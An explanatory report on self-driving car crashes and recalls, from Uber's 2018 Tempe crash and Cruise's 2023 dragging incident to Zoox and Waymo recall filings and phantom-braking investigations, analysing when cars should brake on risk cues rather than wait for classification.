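Positions in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of what a continuous track of Herzberg could have shown. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when radar first detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the next lane, about 6 metres from the kerb. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.8 m/s. At its current speed, the car would reach her path in 3.7 seconds. If she kept walking at the same pace, she would by then be about 12.5 metres from the kerb, near the middle of the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

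A straight line through two positions was thus enough to predict the collision more than a second and a half before the last moment when braking could have stopped the car in time. The prediction did not require classifying her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. But this estimate uses positions that investigators worked out afterwards. The software would have had noisier measurements, and it would have had to match the radar's "vehicle" and the lidar's "other" as the same object.

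Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software was accumulating a history of Herzberg's sideways movement. It still wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because that was the goal it gave to bicycles. The deadline passed during this period. The software needed to keep the history when the label changed and also let it override the goal that came with a label.

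### The later changes and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, with heavily revised software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed and used them together with the possible goals for the new label. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. It also allowed the software to brake hard to reduce the harm of a crash it could not prevent, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At 45 mph, the higher limit shortens the stopping distance from 42 to 32 metres and moves the deadline to start braking from 2.1 to 1.6 seconds before impact. In Tempe, even at the later deadline, the software was predicting that Herzberg would stay in the next lane.

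NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes an internal audit that recommended an independent system to brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Volvo's system also makes classification errors, but a mistake in Uber's labels no longer disables all automatic braking.

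Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed suppression, but this is weak evidence about what would have happened without suppression at 45 mph in Tempe. Uber had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed the car can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits, so it can watch an object for longer before the situation becomes an emergency. Uber had also improved its predictions, which may have prevented some false alarms that removing suppression would otherwise have exposed.

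Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and started braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

The replay can't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history. The new software classified Herzberg correctly and could predict that a pedestrian would cross, so it might have braked in time even if it had still discarded the history whenever the label changed. To measure the effect, Uber could have replayed the crash through the old software with only the history rule changed. It could also have fed the new software the original sequence of wrong labels to test whether it could respond safely without identifying her, which the published replay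 didn't test.

### The Board's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her personal phone. Among the contributing causes, it first listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

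The evidence that the operator was distracted is strong. Video shows her looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and according to phone records, it was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction at that time. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), she says that Uber told her to monitor a work chat channel continuously, while Uber says she was to do so only when she wasn't driving.

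The Board's statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure to classify Herzberg. The Board expected a system under development to make such mistakes, so it examined what Uber had put in place to catch them. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, suppressed its own, and removed the second employee from each car in autumn 2017. It also rarely checked the videos of its operators. However, one of the Board's findings says that Uber failed to manage the risk from the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

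The Board's choice of cause is reasonable for preventing crashes during supervised tests, but less useful for designing a car with no one behind the wheel. Without an operator, the wrong prediction and the weak braking would have remained. The Board does not assign blame, so its probable cause is not a legal verdict. Ryan et al. report that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

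### What one crash can prove

According to the Tempe records, the car detected a person in the road for more than five seconds and still failed to brake because of how it handled object labels. This case alone refutes the assumption that a car can safely ignore an unidentified object until it enters the car's path.

One crash can't show precisely how often this happened. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and one fatal crash in that many trips is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Even that range overstates what the data can show, because the software changed over time and the route is of interest only because the crash happened there. It would be more useful to know how many people had crossed in front of the cars at night, and how often the software had mislabelled them without anyone being hurt.

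The crash also doesn't show how many needless emergency stops the one-second delay had prevented, so we can't tell whether the delay did more harm than good overall. Uber had some reason to worry about such stops, since in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier incidents another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The policy of not braking when a crash was unavoidable is easier to judge, because it could help only when an alarm was still false after the one-second check.

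Researchers have proposed different remedies in response to the crash, and the timeline can at least be used to check whether each would have applied. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to argue for formal requirements on labels, such as classifying an object correctly in at least four of every five frames. Such a requirement could have exposed the problem in testing, where people know the correct label. On the road, the software can check only whether its labels are consistent, and at the last moment when the car could have braked to a full stop in time, it had been consistently labeling Herzberg as a bicycle.

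*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites the crash, along with others, to support combining out-of-distribution detection with a conservative fallback. Uber's software could already flag an unknown object, and it labelled Herzberg "other" several times, but it lacked the conservative fallback. A separate unfamiliarity score might have helped during the second when the software labelled her "bicycle", but a pedestrian pushing a bicycle looks enough like a cyclist that the score could easily have been low. Her movement towards the car's lane was a more direct sign of danger than how unusual she looked.

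## The 2023 San Francisco crash and the choice of fallback action

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco braked for something it had not identified, which Uber's car had failed to do in Tempe. It braked too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and then injured her further by driving on to find a better place to stop.

The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, and had nobody inside. At 9:29 p.m., it and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

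Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) published both, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
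| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | About 19 | The software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
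| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Not given | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

### Braking for occupied space

The software had tracked her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute, but it began to lose track of her after the Nissan hit her. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It could brake without that label because it detected that something occupied the road ahead, the kind of information an occupancy map provides, and presumed that it might be a person. Koopman lists this among the things that went right.

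Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognize her. It actually requested braking about half a second later, when the car had already covered roughly 4.5 of the 6.55 metres.

Braking as soon as the software predicted a collision would still have reduced the impact speed from 18.6 mph to about 15 or 16 mph. This estimate assumes that the brakes take about 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, which is consistent with Exponent's deadline. Much of the analysis of these moments is blacked out, so it isn't clear whether the software was waiting for a stable label, several consistent detections or something else.

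Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software had made predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. If the Cruise car had begun slowing by just 2 metres per second every second when the Nissan hit her, it would have stopped about 6 metres short of where it struck her, even with the same brake delay.

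This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Exponent's case is stronger for human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second after that to brake. Koopman objects that Exponent sometimes holds the software to a higher standard than a person and sometimes to a lower one.

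The car didn't need to predict where the pedestrian would land in order to slow down, even if tracking her through such a crash was "unrealistic", as Cruise employees said. Collisions in the next lane are rare, so slowing for each one would cause few needless delays. Slowing for every pedestrian in the next lane would be much more disruptive.

### How a side impact led to a pullover

When Cruise's software detected a collision, it either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

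After a collision, the software's cautious default was to treat any object, even one it had not classified, as a person outside a vehicle, unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover.

The software had no such default for the location of the impact and estimated it from the object's tracked position just before the collision. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

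Cruise had thus removed one response that depended on classification but left another. The software could respond without identifying what the car had hit, but it still relied on an unreliable estimate of where on the car the impact had occurred. If it had instead assigned a 90% probability to a side impact and 10% to a frontal one, staying still would have been right, because dragging a person is plainly more than nine times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane for a few minutes. Even a correct side-impact label would not have made moving safe, because a person hit by the side of a car may be lying next to its wheels.

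A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the stopping place. The car set off again after about a twentieth of a second.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because of a difference in speed between its wheels, one of which was spinning against her leg. According to Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, the software attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor. If the car had not stopped then, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

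The diagnosis was wrong, but stopping was a suitable response to either a broken sensor or a trapped person. The response was slow, though. The wheel began to slip noticeably 3.8 seconds after impact, the software reacted two seconds later, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Cruise ranked its responses to faults by how well the car could still drive. The car would pull over at the roadside for a moderate fault and stop quickly in its lane only for the most serious. That ranking makes sense for a failing car on a clear road, but it doesn't account for the possibility that someone is under the car.

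The crash suggests that a car's software needs to know more about what has happened to drive off again than to stop. Stopping on a city street is at least tolerable after most events that could trigger it, so a risk cue is enough to justify it. Driving off again is safe after some events and disastrous after others.

### The minimal risk condition

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this state does not guarantee the least possible risk. Moving out of traffic makes another collision less likely, but it can greatly increase the harm to someone the car has already hit.

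The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and then aim to reach a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place, taking into account traffic and road infrastructure. This provision does not mention people under or beside the car, so a designer following it could easily overlook them. A regulator could still object to a manoeuvre like Cruise's, because the regulation elsewhere gives the protection of human life the highest priority.

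The regulation also prevents the system from resuming normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state. This condition applies after the manoeuvre, so it might not have prevented the dragging. Self-checks alone can also satisfy it. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, so a check limited to faults could have cleared the car while a person was underneath it.

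The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the accident rule unchanged but added a more relevant test for cars that park themselves. The tester places an object close to the stationary car, and the car must not start its trip. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A similar test after a simulated collision, with a dummy partly under the bumper, would be closer to what went wrong in San Francisco.

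### Staying still until a person has looked

Koopman recommends that after detecting a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. He argues that the software should at least establish unambiguously where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car.

In San Francisco, a short wait before pulling over could have made a large difference. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing bumps. Emergency crews arrived within about nine minutes and asked the staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

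The most obvious objection to waiting is that the car blocks traffic. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking roads encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. But if somebody is trapped, the rescue will block the lane anyway. Otherwise, the wait may last only as long as staff need to check the cameras, perhaps a minute.

Waiting after a collision would also happen much less often than stopping whenever the software is unsure. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, but only five in which a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian. Waiting after those five collisions would have barely affected the city's traffic. The cars would actually wait more often than that, because the rule would also apply to collisions with unidentified objects and to impacts detected by mistake.

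A stop in a dangerous place is a more serious objection. The right choice can depend on how likely it is that the car has hit a person, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Chance that moving causes a severe injury | Chance that waiting causes one |
|---|---|---|
| City street, unidentified object | 20% | 0.01% |
| Freeway, unidentified object | 0.1% | 1% |
| Freeway, person seen just before impact | 50% | 1% |

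On the city street, waiting is 2,000 times safer than moving. On the freeway, moving to the shoulder is ten times safer than waiting, because most unidentified objects are debris and traffic may hit a stationary car. But if the software detected a person just before the impact, waiting is much safer there too. A car on a railway crossing or next to a fire may also have to move before anyone has checked what it hit. Staying still is therefore a good default on city streets, but it should not be an absolute rule.

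The rule also depends on what the person can see and how well they judge it. Remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but their input led Cruise to rate it as minor 20 minutes later, and the company did not raise the rating until about two hours after the crash. The first videos the car sent did not show the dragging. When cameras might miss someone under the car, staff should keep it still until a person at the scene has checked. They should also call the emergency services. In San Francisco, a bystander called them, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

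Koopman also argues that Cruise removed the human supervisors from its cars too early. The Tempe crash showed that a supervisor can fail to watch the road, but noticing that the car has just run over someone is much easier than watching for hours for a rare hazard.

A stopped car can also move a short distance slowly, rather than staying still or making a full pullover. The 2022 European regulation allows an operator, including a remote one if it is safe, to have a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, about half the top speed of Cruise's pullover. The lower speed would give the operator more time to notice a problem and stop the car, though moving with a person underneath would still be unsafe.

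In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary in the October crash. It did not say whether the update improved the car's estimate of the point of impact or made the car stay still when in doubt. Staying still when in doubt would also protect people in crashes where the estimate was wrong.

Cruise estimated that its old software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles before the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5% at the lower rate and about 39% at the higher rate. One crash isn't enough to determine the true rate, but it is more likely under the higher estimate.

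### A person lying beside a stopped car

A car can also endanger a fallen person without attempting a fallback manoeuvre. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the initial collision. In a statement quoted in Heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, Zoox said the robotaxi stopped after completing its turn.

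Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers a fault in 270 vehicles. A car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could stop detecting a person lying in certain places right beside it, and then resume its journey. Zoox paused its driverless service, updated the software and resumed operations within two weeks.

Cruise's software located the person incorrectly, while Zoox's could lose track of the person altogether. In both cases, the car moved because the software had no current detection of a person in its way. If tracking is suddenly lost for someone who has just fallen beside a car, the person is probably still there and the sensors can't detect them.

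If a tracked object disappears close to the car, the software could, without identifying the object, treat that space as occupied until the sensors detect the object leaving or have a clear view of the empty ground. The software would need to keep the object's tracking history, which Uber's 2018 software did not do. A false detection could hold up the car indefinitely, so remote staff would need a way to release it.

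Zoox said the problem does not arise at higher speeds partly because its cars also have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But it didn't say in its recall report whether the system reacted on May 8, or whether an alert keeps the car from moving. An alert alone may not be enough, since Cruise's staff connected within seconds and were still too late to stop the car from setting off.

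## Robotaxi recall filings from 2024 to 2026

Zoox and Waymo filed at least ten recalls between June 2024 and November 2026, including Zoox's recall over people lying beside its cars. In six of the others, the cars' response to a danger failed at a different point in each case. None of these six filings reports an injury.

| Where the response failed | Case | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
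| Danger not detected | Zoox, heavy smoke | July 2026 | 105 | Software update, not yet released when Zoox filed |
| Response too weak | Waymo, flood water | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on weather and routes, with a final remedy in development |
| Damage underestimated | Waymo, utility pole | June 2024 | 672 | Software and map updates |
| Prediction too confident | Zoox, car leaving a driveway | May 2025 | 270 | Software update |
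| Danger outweighed or not recognized | Waymo, freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |
| Stop ended too soon | Waymo, school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update |

### What the filings contain and leave out

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA on a standard form, the Part 573 report. The company itself describes the defect, the risk, the cause, how it discovered the defect and what it will do about it. In five of these six reports, the entry for the cause is blank or marked "not reported". In the sixth, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), on the overconfident prediction, Zoox's entry for the cause mostly repeats its description of the defect.

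All six reports list the share of vehicles with the defect as 100% because every recalled car ran the affected software, so the figure doesn't show how often the software failed. The number of vehicles is also a poor measure of exposure because fleets have grown quickly. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024, 1,212 in May 2025 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and 4,488 in November 2026. If a fault had stayed equally common per car, it would have caused more than six times as many incidents at the end of that period as at the start.

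In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported 12 citations for the school-bus fault between September 25 and November 14, but not the fleet's mileage. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened an investigation into Waymo and school buses in October 2025. At that rate, Waymo received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The number of stopped school buses that the cars met would be a better denominator, but Waymo didn't give it.

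The company also decides which events to include in the chronology. Before Waymo filed the school-bus recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether it planned to file one and pointed to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone. Waymo's chronology lists only the company's own analysis and committee decisions, and omits Topka's question and the federal investigation.

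Recall filings omit the encounters that cars handled correctly, so they can't be used alone to compare failure rates. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 unidentified objects in a year and fails to brake for 10 of them, and it meets 1,000 stopped school buses and wrongly passes 5. The filings would include twice as many failures with unidentified objects as with buses, even though the cars were 50 times as likely to fail when they met a bus.

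### Smoke and flood water

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. First responders then placed cones across two of the three through lanes. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox didn't say what finally made the car brake, so a risk cue, such as an obstacle inside the smoke, may have triggered the braking late. Software that has learned to disregard exhaust could also disregard smoke, though Zoox doesn't say this happened.

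A car can respond to smoke without recognizing it if it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 15 metres ahead, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its top speed is 36 km/h. The same rule works in fog. But the car could still creep into a fire scene and get in the firefighters' way. To stay out, it has to recognize the smoke, or someone has to tell it about the fire. Zoox was preparing software that detects heavy smoke better, and in the meantime it strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires.

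On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The water was impassable. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars could respond this way on "higher speed roadways". Waymo doesn't explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. Perhaps the software needed more certainty before stopping there because a stop carries a greater risk of a rear-end crash.

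Slowing is a good response to doubt if the lower speed itself reduces the harm, or if the car uses the extra time to look and can still stop. Hitting a box at 10 mph does far less damage than hitting it at 40 mph, but slowing down does little to reduce the harm from driving into deep water. Suppose the harm in both cases is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and a needless slowdown is a twentieth as bad as a needless stop. If slowing averts 95% of the harm from a box, the car should stop only when the chance of real danger exceeds about 16%. If slowing averts just 10% of the harm from deep water, that threshold falls to about 1%, so a system that uses one threshold for both will be wrong about at least one of them.

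Waymo's interim remedy avoided the decision by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. The company began doing this on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA replied that Waymo also had to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy.

### A misjudged pole and an overconfident prediction

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

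- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else that the car would avoid stood near the pole.

If each of the four conditions held one time in ten and they were independent, all four would hold once in 10,000 encounters. They are probably not independent in an alley, where poles often stand on the paved surface without a kerb and a car that pulls over has to drive close to them.

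A damage score can account for how hard an object is, which an occupancy map doesn't, but if the software learns from examples which things are hard, the score can be as wrong as a label. Waymo doesn't say whether its software had recognized the pole as a pole, so this may not have been an unrecognized input. The company improved the software's response to poles and "pole-like permanent objects" and added the missing road edges to its maps. Every affected car had both updates by June 6. A more general precaution would be to set a minimum damage score for any tall object that the software can't confidently identify, though cars would then make some detours around empty cardboard boxes.

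Zoox issued a recall in May 2025 after one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on April 8. Zoox found that when a vehicle edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could be too confident that the vehicle would keep going. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and, at speeds above 40 mph, could not correct the mistake in time. Cars often edge out of driveways, so an unfamiliarity score would probably have been low.

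A prediction must be extremely reliable before a car can safely depend on it. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, slowing down is justified once the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. To be 95% sure that dangerous errors are rarer than that, engineers would need about 3,000 similar encounters without one. Choosing a speed that is safe whether the other car continues or stops is easier, and this is the approach of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

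Zoox first paused all driverless service, then resumed it two days later in areas where its cars drove below 40 mph. It had updated every vehicle by April 17. The temporary speed restriction increased the safety margin without requiring better predictions.

### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall is the best test so far of a remedy triggered by uncertainty. Waymo's report to NHTSA lists 13 incidents. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

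One of the two explanations in Waymo's filing is that the seven cars gave another hazard too much priority. If so, they may have driven into a worse danger while responding to one sign of risk. A planner that is avoiding a hazard and looking for free space could easily choose an empty closed lane.

The June remedy improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. Its rule of slowing when the car "may be" in one still depends on a category, but it requires less certainty than waiting for a firm identification. Slowing can save a worker's life, and if there is no construction zone, the car loses only some speed, provided that traffic behind can adjust. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 24 metres from 35 mph.

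Waymo first reported the recall to NHTSA on June 17 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. It began returning to freeways on June 25. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) expected its cars to be back on Bay Area freeways around the start of August.

Incursions into closed lanes also recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing covers 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, the last three on November 9. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

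On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no permanent remedy when it filed and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, the remedy is to stay off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lifts the ban. Potter reports no timetable.

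The June remedy was therefore not good enough, but we can't tell from the published counts which part of it failed. A car that detects a possible closure and crawls through it counts as one incident, as does a car that detects nothing and drives through at 65 mph. The cars' speeds in the autumn incidents would show whether the slowing rule worked. We also can't compare the 11 autumn incidents with the 13 in spring without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

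### Stops that ended too soon

In the school-bus cases, Waymo's cars recognized the hazard and slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but moved off before the bus had finished loading or unloading. Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had existed for some time, but a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. The system began to calculate that the waiting car might be in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

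An update to one part of the software had thus disrupted how two other parts worked together. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus, and updated all the cars between November 5 and 17, 2025.

Incidents continued, and the NTSB is investigating school-bus incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, among others. On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*), an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

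The period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so the share of incidents in each doesn't by itself show whether the weekly rate fell. The update ended about 8 weeks after the first known incident, and the query came about 50 weeks later. The weekly rate fell by about three quarters if 60% of the incidents came after the update, but tripled if 95% did. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, although those months include the summer holidays and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

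Waymo's other recall of November 2026 involved a car that was following a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction, much as Zoox's cars moved off after losing track of a person beside them. Waymo finished updating its fleet on November 6, about two weeks before filing.

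A car could avoid both errors by staying stopped until it detects that the reason for stopping has ended. It would wait for a bus to turn off its lights and fold back its arm. If an officer had stopped it, it would wait for a new signal or a clear view of the intersection with nobody directing traffic. Remote staff would again need a way to release the car, such as when a bus breaks down with its lights flashing.

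### What the remedies changed

The remedies for smoke, poles and construction zones, three of the six, improved how the software recognized or responded to a hazard the company had named. The school-bus remedy mainly changed a priority, the interim flood remedy kept cars away from the hazard, and Zoox didn't describe its 2025 update in any detail.

One explanation for these remedies is that the cars could not recognise the hazards. This is plausible for smoke and closed lanes, which may contain no obstacle to avoid. But the recall process also favours such remedies. The company uses the form to describe a particular defect and how the new software differs, and it is easier to show that a car now responds to poles than that it has become more careful in general.

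Fixing one known hazard may do little for the next. A car that has learned to recognize smoke, for example, is probably no better prepared for a fallen power line. The temporary measures were more general. Keeping cars off freeways, away from likely floods or below 40 mph reduced the danger from things the software still could not handle, including some that nobody had listed, but it also meant lost or slower service.

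### How to compare the two policies

None of the filings compares waiting to classify an input before responding with responding to risk cues. A company could make that comparison by running two versions of its software that differ only in whether the car waits for a category before it slows or stops.

The most direct method would be to give each version to half the fleet, but it would be slow. At the mileage and citation rate of autumn 2025, Waymo would need about a year, and nearly 70 incidents, to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version halved illegal school-bus passes. A regulator is unlikely to let half a fleet keep a known fault for that long. The method would not work for smoke, because Zoox had found only one smoke event.

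Replaying recorded trips through both versions would be faster. The sample would have to include ordinary trips, because incidents alone would reveal the hazards each version missed but hardly any of its needless stops. The company could then weight the two kinds of error by the harm they do, compare the versions, and find the ratio of harms at which their ranking would reverse. Recorded traffic can't react when the new software brakes, so the company would also have to simulate the drivers behind. Rare dangers such as smoke and deep water would need staged tests on a closed course, preferably with some hazards the developers had not been told about.

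## What false alarms cost in service

A company comparing two versions of its driving software has to decide how much weight to give a needless stop. Most of the evidence of harm from these stops comes from human-driven cars, because millions of them can brake automatically, while robotaxis still number in the thousands.

### Investigations of needless braking

A car that brakes when nothing is in its way may be hit from behind, and the braking itself can hurt the people inside. NHTSA has investigated complaints of this "phantom braking" in several Tesla and Honda models. In the table, complaints are those sent to the agency, while crashes and injury incidents are allegations from all sources.

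| Models | Cars covered | Complaints | Crashes | Injury incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded in 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 106 | 3 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025 |

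The Tesla complaints were about adaptive cruise control and more advanced driver assistance, not emergency braking. Drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead. NHTSA had counted 354 complaints when it opened its investigation in February 2022, and 758 by May (NHTSA, 2022). Complaints tended to rise after publicity, including news of the investigation. Tesla's own records brought the total to about 25,900 reports, or 3.7 for every 100 cars, and none involved a crash. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

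A calculation helps explain the lack of crashes. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the length of the delay. When the car ahead slows by 15 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react ends up about 10 metres closer. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres. But if the car ahead brakes to a stop, that driver would need 44 metres, so the cars collide.

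The Honda complaints were about emergency braking, which is usually harder. The CR-V and Accord drew about a quarter as many complaints per car as the Teslas, but those complaints included crashes, so complaint counts are a poor guide to harm. At least 46 of the 93 injury incidents NHTSA counted involved no reported crash, presumably because hard braking can injure people by itself. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA reports three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

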